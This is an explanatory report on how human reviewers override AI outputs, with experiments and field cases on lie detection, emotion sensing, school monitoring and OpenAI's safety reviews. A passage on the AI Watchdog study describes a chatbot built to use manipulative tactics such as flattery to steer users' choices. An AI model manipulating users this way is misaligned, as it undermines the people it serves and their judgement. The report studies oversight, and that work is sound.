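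If a machine is right with probability p, a reviewer's overrides raise accuracy only if she rejects its wrong answers more than p / (1 − p) times as often as its right ones. That threshold is 2.2 times for a machine that is right 69% of the time and 12.3 times for one that is right 92.5% of the time. Kokje and colleagues' participants rejected wrong answers about 11.9 times as often as right ones. The more accurate the machine, the more selective a reviewer has to be to improve on it, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

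### A discriminatory machine

Face-matching errors concern single cases, but a system can also be consistently wrong by favouring one group over another. The EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to protect people from this bias. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested that protection on 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

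In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a system that used both and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

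The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. They favoured women when they decided without help, lost this preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

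The professionals often went against the system's advice, though. Even when its grades for two applicants were two steps apart, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can still change who gets hired, and the professionals rejected discriminatory advice no more often than other advice.

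The payment scheme makes this result harder to interpret. Professionals earned more if their applicants performed well, and nothing for being fair, so anyone trying to maximize their pay had no reason to reject the discriminatory system. Real employers may create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

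### What makes an override more likely

The experiments suggest four influences on whether people overrule a machine: the social cost of accepting its verdict, their confidence in themselves, their existing preferences, and what they have heard about the machine's accuracy.

People may accept a machine's reassurances more readily than its accusations because a false accusation of lying hurts the accused and embarrasses the accuser. Truth bias predicts the same pattern, but it affects what people believe rather than what they are willing to say. The experiments can't fully separate the two explanations. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges leaned towards "truth" although the experiment attached no stated penalty to an accusation, which suggests that belief matters. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, accusations did cost writers money, but people who expected to feel guilty about a false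 accusation were no less likely to ask for the algorithm's verdict. People might also use a machine to shift the blame for an accusation, which would fit the behaviour of those who paid for a verdict, but the experiment did not test this directly.

Self-confidence more consistently predicts whether people overrule the machine. In Loconte and colleagues' study, people who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers asked participants how they compared themselves with the system after the task, so some may have lost faith in it because they kept disagreeing with it.

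In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people about their confidence before showing them a system's answers in a face-matching task. The system was right 95% of the time, and participants knew this. Their average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with help. Those who thought the system was better than they were gained a median of 60% of the improvement open to them, compared with 22% for the 25 who thought they were better than the system. These 25 were not noticeably more skilled than the others when working alone. Across the whole sample, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

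People may even know that they will overrule correct answers. Before the assisted part of the task, 127 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score below 95%, although they could have scored 95% by accepting every answer the system gave. Only 12 expected to score higher than that, though a few participants did reach 100% with the system's help.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with an AI system's advice as without it. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair system reduced discrimination by gender but not by nationality. A reviewer who overrules a fair system may therefore restore a bias that its designers had removed.

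Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a system when they are told it is more accurate. Loconte and colleagues' participants moved 17 points away from accusations by a system with 89% accuracy and 22 points away from those by a system with 54%, a small difference given that the second system was barely better than guessing. Kokje and colleagues describe their earlier face-matching study, in which people followed the same AI system more when they believed it was more accurate. But Carragher and Hancock found no difference in performance between people who knew a system's exact accuracy and people who knew only that it was right on most pairs. Neither group did worse when working with a system that was right on only 55% of pairs. Participants may have noticed its mistakes, which would be much harder with a lie detector.

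None of these four influences depends on whether the machine is wrong in a given case, so changing them would mainly affect how often a nurse overrides it rather than how well she chooses when to do so.

### From written lies to emotion readings

None of these experiments tested people who review emotion readings in their work. The three lie-detection experiments used only written statements, so judges could not hear the writers or question them as a nurse can with a caller. Loconte and colleagues note that people can detect lies about 70% of the time when they use tested interviewing methods or rules for what to look for.

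Some research on emotion recognition deliberately hides the machine's answers from people, so it can't show when they would overrule it. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), people and the AI model GPT-4o identified emotions in standard tests that show only a person's eyes, and the researchers combined their answers by vote. People didn't see the model's answers because the researchers wanted to avoid excessive trust and distrust. Glickman and Sharot's experiments with sad and happy faces are closer to a reviewer's situation. Participants kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, though their later judgements still drifted towards its bias.

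Like the faces in those experiments, the statements in the lie-detection studies were an artificial mix, about half of them lies. Suppose instead that only 20 of 1,000 statements are lies, which is closer to the share of distressed callers on the advice line, and that everyone behaves as in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment. The program alone would accuse 15 liars and 392 honest people. People who could overrule it would accuse five liars and 235 honest people. Their overrides would raise overall accuracy from 60% to 75%, although overrides sharply reduced accuracy in the experiment. But these people accuse liars and honest writers at almost the same rate, so the service would do as well by accusing a quarter of the writers at random.

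Most participants, apart from the hiring and banking professionals, were members of the public with little or nothing at stake. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests that people may agree with an AI system more readily when a wrong decision has no consequences. The participants also had more time than a nurse may have. Those in Loconte and colleagues' study spent an average of 49 seconds on each statement, with no deadline. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely on the machine more when they are rushed.

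The direction of overrides could also differ for emotion readings. A nurse has most reason to fear missing a caller in danger, so she might overrule low scores more readily than high ones. But she would also have a reason to resist a high score if it would send police to the caller's door.

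## What human reviewers do in systems already in use

No company or public agency appears to have published figures on how often human reviewers override an emotion-sensing system in everyday use. The field evidence consists of a few counts of false alarms, companies' descriptions of their own procedures, one well-documented decision not to call the police, and several trials that public bodies abandoned.

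### Monitoring students' writing

In 2023, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, bought software called Gaggle to scan what students write on their school accounts. According to Lawrence Public Schools, artificial intelligence and "trained safety experts" review the material, and school administrators receive an alert if a student shows signs of self-harm, depression, suicidal thoughts or violence. The company's staff see the writing but don't know the student, while school officials can talk to the student.

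Gaggle sent the Lawrence school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. If the company's staff checked every alert, as the district's description suggests, they let through nearly 800 that school officials later dismissed. The figures exclude alerts the staff had already removed, so they don't show how much their check achieved.

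This two-thirds is the closest thing to an override rate from real use of emotion sensing. Officials didn't simply accept the alerts they received, but their own judgement is the only evidence that the ones they dismissed were false. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of the students whose alerts were dismissed were in danger, or how many students in danger never triggered an alert.

Reviewers can also dismiss a false alert too late to keep it from affecting the student. Administrators questioned one Lawrence student who had written that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. The officials could clear up the mistake by asking the student, but this meant a false alarm had led to questioning over a joke.

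Before the launch, school board member G.R. Gordon-Ross expected "fewer false hits" and more useful alerts than the district's existing filter produced, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district soon will have software that uses AI*. Soon after the launch, he and the superintendent said that staff had been unprepared and overwhelmed, and they blamed insufficient training, the newspaper reported in *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. Even an average of four alerts a day across a district can be a lot of work, because each one may require somebody to read the material, find the student and perhaps call a parent. The early weeks may also have been busier than the average.

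Emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a republished news investigation. Gaggle said this was why it let people open screenshots of students' writing without a login for the first 72 hours. In Vancouver, Washington, the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, while others concerned things like a student's essay on consent. Reviewing an alert can reveal private information about a student even if the official then rejects it. The records potentially outed at least six students to school officials, according to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

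Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the company designed the measure itself. A student who is alive after an alert may never have been in danger, so counting alerts can't establish how many lives the software saved. A 2023 report by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from AI surveillance in schools. Its co-author Benjamin Boudreaux pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counselors to respond.

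Students sued the Lawrence district over the searches. By October 2025, the district had replaced Gaggle with different monitoring software without a board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025).

### Suicide alerts from ChatGPT

For its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a similar sequence of software, trained reviewers and then someone who knows the user. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it sent threats against others to human reviewers but did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it began to alert parents who had linked their accounts to their teenager's. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small trained team reviews each case that the software detects, and the company contacts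 parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and considers this better than staying silent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Reviewers then examine the situation, and the contact receives a message only if the reviewers find there may be a serious safety concern. When the parental alerts began, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that they would probably arrive hours after a conversation was flagged. OpenAI aims to finish the Trusted Contact review in under an hour, but even that may be too long for someone in immediate danger.

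The reviewers see the evidence and can stop a false alarm, but they don't know the user, and OpenAI describes no step in which they speak to the user. The contact knows the user and can speak to them, but sees only a message that suicide came up in a worrying way. Withholding the conversation protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't judge whether the reviewers misread a dark joke or a piece of fiction.

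Users learn about a possible notification before it goes out, which is more warning than callers to the advice line get. They can remove their contact in the settings at any time, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this stops a review already under way. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user gets no warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact.

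Most of the missed cases may involve people who never signed up for Trusted Contact. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, and it didn't work in voice conversations. To calculate an override rate, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software sends to reviewers and how many of those the reviewers dismiss.

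### A decision not to call the police

Reviewers can also agree that an alert is justified but decide against the most serious response. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

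At the time, OpenAI's rule for referring an account to the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified planning that met this threshold when it reviewed the account. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. She wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. Since the evidence is the same in both cases, the decision depended largely on a rule that the company had written before anyone read the messages.

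The killings vindicated the employees who had wanted to warn the police about this user. But judging the old threshold would also require knowing how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody, which this case doesn't show. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it also considers the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. A referral might not have prevented the attack, either. Police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The ban didn't end her use of ChatGPT, as OpenAI discovered a second account after the police released her name.

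On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, with limited redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order came in negligence lawsuits by survivors, victims' families and the provincial government, and it may soon let outsiders read much of the material the reviewers had.

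According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers now assess the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it didn't disclose how many conversations these came from, which countries they went to or how many led to charges. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to including particular figures.

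Rijo describes one referral that led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the authorities who detained him had less of the conversation than the reviewers who referred him.

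### Lie detection at borders, benefit offices and police stations

iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, tried out an online interview for travellers. An animated border guard asked questions while software analysed the traveller's face for signs of lying, and a real guard could then use the result to decide on further checks. The developers had tested the lie detector on only 32 people, and it was right about three-quarters of the time.

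In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took the lie-detection test at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She said she had answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four answers as false. A Hungarian officer told her that the result would call for further checks, but nobody carried them out. This doesn't show that officers would override the software in real use, because the trial used volunteers and the officer had no duty to act on the score. The reporter learned her score only later, by requesting her data. There seems to be no published figure for how often guards disagreed with the system.

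Between 2007 and 2010, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions funded trials of "voice risk analysis", a form of lie detection in which software looked for signs of stress in benefit claimants' voices during phone calls. The employee on the call saw the result. Callers who seemed low-risk could have their claims handled faster, while others faced more questions or had to supply more evidence. The department ended the trials after it evaluated the technology and could not show that it worked effectively and consistently.

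Officials can check a benefit claim against bank records or visit the claimant's home, so this use offered a better test of accuracy than most. But the staff had also learned how to question callers and listen for inconsistencies. If a call led them to a false claim, they might have detected it through their questions rather than the software. A trial that recorded only the final classification of each call couldn't show which method had worked, or how often employees had disregarded the software.

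Spain's national police used a program called VeriPol to identify false robbery reports from the words in the written statements. Its developers, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, reported in 2018 that it classified about 91% of past reports correctly. During a one-week trial in Murcia and Málaga in 2017, police identified 64 false reports with its help, far more than they usually did. Officers questioned the people whose reports looked suspicious, so they could reject the program's classification if they found the story credible.

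The trial's main weakness is that the officers knew which reports the program had flagged. Officers who expect a lie may press harder for a confession, and a confession made under that pressure is poor evidence that the program was right. The comparison with earlier years also can't show how much of the result came from the program and how much from a week of unusually thorough questioning. The Spanish news organization Civio reported in 2025 that the police had stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. No figures appear to have been published on how often officers rejected its verdicts between the trial and then.

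### Call centres and job interviews

A call-centre worker may be free to ignore a single reading but not the system as a whole. In 2019 Kevin Roose of The New York Times described software from a company called Cogito at an American call centre of the insurer MetLife. It analysed conversations as they happened and displayed a heart when the worker seemed to be showing too little empathy, or a speedometer when he was talking too fast. The worker could ignore these prompts, but the software recorded them for his supervisor and notified the supervisor if the worker minimized its window.

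A worker might ignore the heart prompt because the customer obviously wants a quick answer, but nobody would record that as an override. The supervisor would see only that the worker had received another prompt. Another worker might obey the prompt to avoid a bad record, without accepting that he lacked empathy. MetLife said that customer satisfaction had risen by 13%, which is relevant to whether the prompts were useful but not to whether they were accurate.

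In hiring, a recruiter usually has more formal authority but may never look at applicants the software ranks low. HireVue, an American company, used to score recorded job interviews partly on applicants' facial movements, and announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. An employer could watch any recording and disagree with its score, but the software saved time mainly by letting recruiters skip some recordings. If a recruiter watches the top 50 of 500 interviews and rejects ten, her override rate is 20% among the people she saw and zero among the other 450. Reporting only the 20% figure would overstate how actively she reviewed the software's rankings.

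### Override rates from tools that don't sense emotions

Two public agencies have produced figures on how often human reviewers overrode a tool's output. Those tools predicted unemployment or reoffending from records and interviews, so these figures are only analogies for emotion sensing.

Polish employment offices used software to assign jobseekers to categories that determined what help they could get. Staff changed the assigned category in 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicized by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some managers discouraged or forbade such changes, so the low rate is weak evidence that staff agreed with the software.

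In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and the result can affect decisions about leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's result in 3.2% of cases. This is more than five times the Polish rate, but Catalan staff were not necessarily more independent, because professionals there supply many of the judgements from which RisCanvi calculates its result, such as how a prisoner has responded to treatment. A psychologist who has already put her opinion into the tool may have little reason to reject its result. A nurse on the advice line contributes nothing to the distress score she sees, so a similar rate there would mean something different.

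### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines three things: how often the machine is wrong, how often reviewers reject its wrong readings, and how often they reject its right ones. If *e* is the share of readings that are wrong, then:

override rate = *e* × (share of wrong readings rejected) + (1 − *e*) × (share of right readings rejected)

Very different services can therefore have the same override rate. In each of these three invented services, reviewers override 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no readings, or 4%.

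| | Wrong readings | Wrong readings rejected | Right readings rejected | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, selective reviewers | 50 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Good software, unselective reviewers | 50 | 2 | 38 | 86 |
| Poor software, passive reviewers | 400 | 38 | 2 | 364 |

A manager who saw only the 4% override rate couldn't tell which of these services she was running. In the first, a low rate is appropriate because there are few errors to correct. In the second, reviewers cause more mistakes than they fix. In the third, nearly every override is justified, but reviewers override too rarely.

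A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Polish staff changed only 58 of every 10,000 cases, so they can't have corrected more than 58 errors. If other evidence showed that the software had put 10% of jobseekers in the wrong category, at least 94% of its errors would have survived the human check. Passive reviewing would then be a likely explanation, though staff might also have lacked the information to notice the errors or the permission to correct them. If the software had been wrong in only 0.5% of cases, 58 changes would have been enough to correct every error.

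A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The officials in Lawrence who dismissed almost two-thirds of their alerts may have been very good at recognizing homework and jokes, or they may have become so used to false alarms that they dismissed some real ones. In some experiments, people overrode the system often but rejected right and wrong verdicts about equally often.

The rate also depends on what an organization counts. At OpenAI, reviewers confirmed the alert about the Tumbler Ridge user and banned her account. A simple log would record that they agreed with the software but omit the important disagreement, which was over whether to call the police. In Lawrence, a log might list the student in Crocs as a successful override without recording that administrators had questioned the student first. If a clerk changes an answer on a form so that the software produces the category she wants,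 she has overruled the software, but no override is recorded.

Even an organization that follows up its cases may struggle to learn how often the machine was wrong, because acting on a reading changes what happens next. A prisoner kept in jail because of a high risk score cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. When a counselor talks to a student after an alert and the student comes to no harm, the alert may have been false or the conversation may have helped. The outcome is easier to interpret when nobody acts, but those are mostly cases that the software did not flag or the reviewer thought were safe. A school that checked only dismissed alerts could learn how many students its officials had wrongly left without help, but not how many of the students they helped had needed it.

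## Designs and tests meant to make review effective

If a service finds that its nurses are letting wrong scores stand, it needs to know why before it chooses a remedy. For example, more training won't help a nurse who has only 20 seconds for each caller. The nurse may need more time, but even that won't be enough if a manager forbids overrides.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed the four conditions that the EDPS later adopted. They reason that oversight exists to reduce risk, and that a person can reliably reduce it only if some action would prevent the harm, she knows this, she can carry the action out, and she wants to.

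| Condition | The advice-line nurse meets it if | She fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: her actions can make a real difference | She can move a caller or send an ambulance | A supervisor routinely restores the software's order |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation | She can question the caller and knows how often alerts are false | She sees only a score of 0.62 |
| Self-control: she can choose an action and follow it through | She is rested and alert | She is exhausted, or the work is so dull that her mind wanders |
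| Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly | She wants each caller to get the right response | She approves everything to meet a target for calls per hour |

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and someone who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. A nurse who couldn't have changed the result would be neither morally responsible nor an effective overseer. People seem to sense this. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

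Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each condition is enough. For emotion readings, the second condition may sometimes be impossible to meet. If a man in acute distress speaks calmly and says he can wait, even a rested and well-meaning nurse with full authority may have no way to tell that he is distressed.

### Judging before the score appears

If the nurse rates a caller before she sees the score, the score can't influence her rating. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click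 a button to see it. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and they didn't raise overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing functions when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%). The three forcing functions had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. Participants found these designs more complex, and they tended to do best on questions the AI got wrong when using the designs they liked and trusted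 least.

When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from the hurdles. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait when they judged loan applications with AI help, so the trait would be a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

Having a nurse judge a call before she sees the software's result is harder on the advice line than in an experiment. If she reviews only alerts, she knows before listening that the caller scored at least 0.8. To prevent this, the service would have to mix in callers from the ordinary queue, and 30 of them a day would double her work. Judging first also doesn't protect her from picking up the software's biases. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answer first on every trial, and their answers still drifted towards the network's bias.

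### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A milder change is to tell the nurse what the software noticed without telling her what to do. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, and built a biased model that suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

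Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. When the same model only flagged a "risk of violence", neither difference was significant. Non-experts showed the same pattern.

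The flags may have been safer because people mostly ignored them. An unbiased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.74, but an unbiased flag multiplied them by only 1.57, and neither biased nor unbiased flags had a significant effect on non-experts. Softer wording therefore weakens the effect of good advice as well as bad. The experiment measured bias, not accuracy, so it can't show whether a service would be better off overall using flags.

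"Risk of violence" is still a reading, like "distressed". A stricter design would hide the label and play the nurse the ten seconds of the call that most affected the score. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that designs that offer supporting information without a recommendation still explain only the machine's decision. The software would choose those ten seconds for their effect on its score, and a nurse who knew that might listen for trouble in them, much as teachers gave lower marks for language when software had highlighted ordinary sentences. Hearing the clip would also take her longer than reading a number.

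### Confidence scores and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant benefit from confidence scores or explanations, which are meant to help reviewers judge when and why to doubt the machine. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, however, people who looked for the shortest path through a network, or corrected spelling and grammar, followed fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a full explanation. Partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, helped less.

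*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests a way to reconcile such findings. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it, so an explanation should help when it makes checking easier. Anyone can check the length of a path by adding up the lengths along it, but a nurse who reads "high pitch, long pauses" can confirm the pitch and the pauses without learning whether distress caused them.

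Sterz and colleagues describe a different way to use uncertainty, called conformal prediction. The machine gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has made decisions more accurate on some tasks. With emotions, though, the guarantee would cover only the labels developers used to calibrate the system, such as listeners' opinions, not what callers felt.

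### Delays, warnings and training

The most direct way to slow reviewers down is to make them stop and write something, but recent results are discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, at set points. Participants without protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. An on-screen warning when the tactic appeared cut this to 53.7%. But people who also had to write a response to the warning did not do detectably better than those without protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing functions did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice.

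Delay is more practical when it applies to only a few cases. Pausing for 30 seconds before each of 30 alerts would take the advice line only 15 minutes a day, but the same pause for every caller would take up a nurse's whole shift.

Warning people in advance that an AI makes errors takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute found that students followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions after reading that it was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same. In a later experiment, they used a general warning about AI errors and added a group who worked without AI. The warning gave some protection against the AI's bias, but participants with AI help still made more errors than those who worked alone.

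Training can go further by showing reviewers the system's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's mistakes during training got better at spotting them later. The advice line could play nurses recordings of breathless callers whom the software had wrongly scored as distressed. But this training would cover only errors that somebody has already found, and it may also lead nurses to distrust accurate scores, as a warning did with Subramanya and colleagues' participants. A sensible course would therefore also include scores that look wrong but are right.

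### Caseloads and the reviewer's job

No published trial seems to have tested a limit on how many cases someone may review. The argument for a limit comes from general knowledge about work. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that undermine oversight, and people in a face-matching experiment relied more on the machine when rushed. A limit also needs a rule for the cases above it. If a nurse may handle 30 alerts in a shift and 45 arrive, the service has to pay for a second nurse, let 15 alerts through unchecked or make 15 callers wait. It could also raise the cut-off for alerts until only 30 remain, but that would leave more callers in distress in the ordinary queue.

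In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what overseeing an AI is like. They gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards, participants said they needed to understand their role and the AI's weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues.

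The participants then designed their own screens. Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test, because it would have tempted them to regrade everything. Others sorted the tests so they could start where the AI was least confident. The researchers used these ideas and a theory of job design to develop 12 considerations, such as giving reviewers varied cases and showing them what their corrections changed.

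Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people caught, so their considerations are proposals for improving jobs, with no evidence yet that they improve decisions. Those two aims can conflict. Participants disliked redoing the AI's task, but a nurse does that when she judges a caller before seeing the score. Sorting callers by the software's confidence would also mean she reviews last the caller whose steady voice it had confidently misread. Several participants wanted a chatty AI "colleague", which the researchers warn may increase bias.

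### Protecting staff who disagree

Having to justify a decision can make a reviewer more careful, but also more likely to defer to the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if she can't easily explain her doubts. For example, "He didn't sound right" is hard to defend against a score of 0.3. A service could ask for an equally short reason whether she accepts or rejects the score, and promise that a single honest mistake won't count against her.

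No trial appears to have tested such protection either. It would mean more writing for everyone and would protect harmful overrides along with good ones. In several of the experiments on overruling machines, people rejected right answers about as readily as wrong ones. The service therefore needs some way to tell whether a nurse who often disagrees with the system does so for good reason.

### Testing the reviewers

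Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the organization can run an experiment to see whether reviewers actually catch errors. A checklist is cheap, but a service could tick every box while its nurses approved everything. Experiments are slow, need specialists, and may not carry over to another workplace or the next version of the software. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best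 one available.

One way to test reviewers is to insert cases with known answers into their work. Nour and Weilnhammer (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases with set levels of urgency, and a service could build similar cases for nurses. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.6% of emergencies, but they were much less precise at intermediate levels. A test made only of obvious emergencies and non-emergencies would therefore overstate a reviewer's accuracy. Telling reviewers about the test would also inflate their results, because people who know they are looking for errors pay more attention to the machine's answers than they do at work.

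A second experiment compares reviewers who see the reading with reviewers who don't. Suppose two groups of nurses judge the same 200 recorded calls, of which the software judged 160 correctly. These are the average numbers of right answers:

| | Nurses without the score | Nurses with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 calls the software got right | 124 | 144 |
| 40 calls the software got wrong | 26 | 14 |
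| All 200 calls | 150 | 158 |

The nurses did better with the score, which helped them on 20 calls and misled them on 12. The software alone was right on 160 calls. The nurses who saw the score corrected 14 of the software's errors but introduced 16 new ones, so they were right on 158.

The nurses introduced two more errors than they corrected, but whether their review was worthwhile depends on which errors they were. Suppose 40 of the 200 callers were in acute distress. Of the 14 corrected errors, eight were missed callers and six were false alarms. Of the 16 new errors, three were missed callers and 13 were false alarms. Review therefore found five more distressed callers but caused seven more unnecessary urgent responses, which seems worthwhile. But on the real line, only 20 callers in 1,000 are in acute distress. At the same error rates, review would find two or three more of them a day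 and cause about 43 more unnecessary responses.

The sample would also have to be much larger. A difference between 75% and 79% correct could easily arise by chance in 200 calls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the service would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements from each group.

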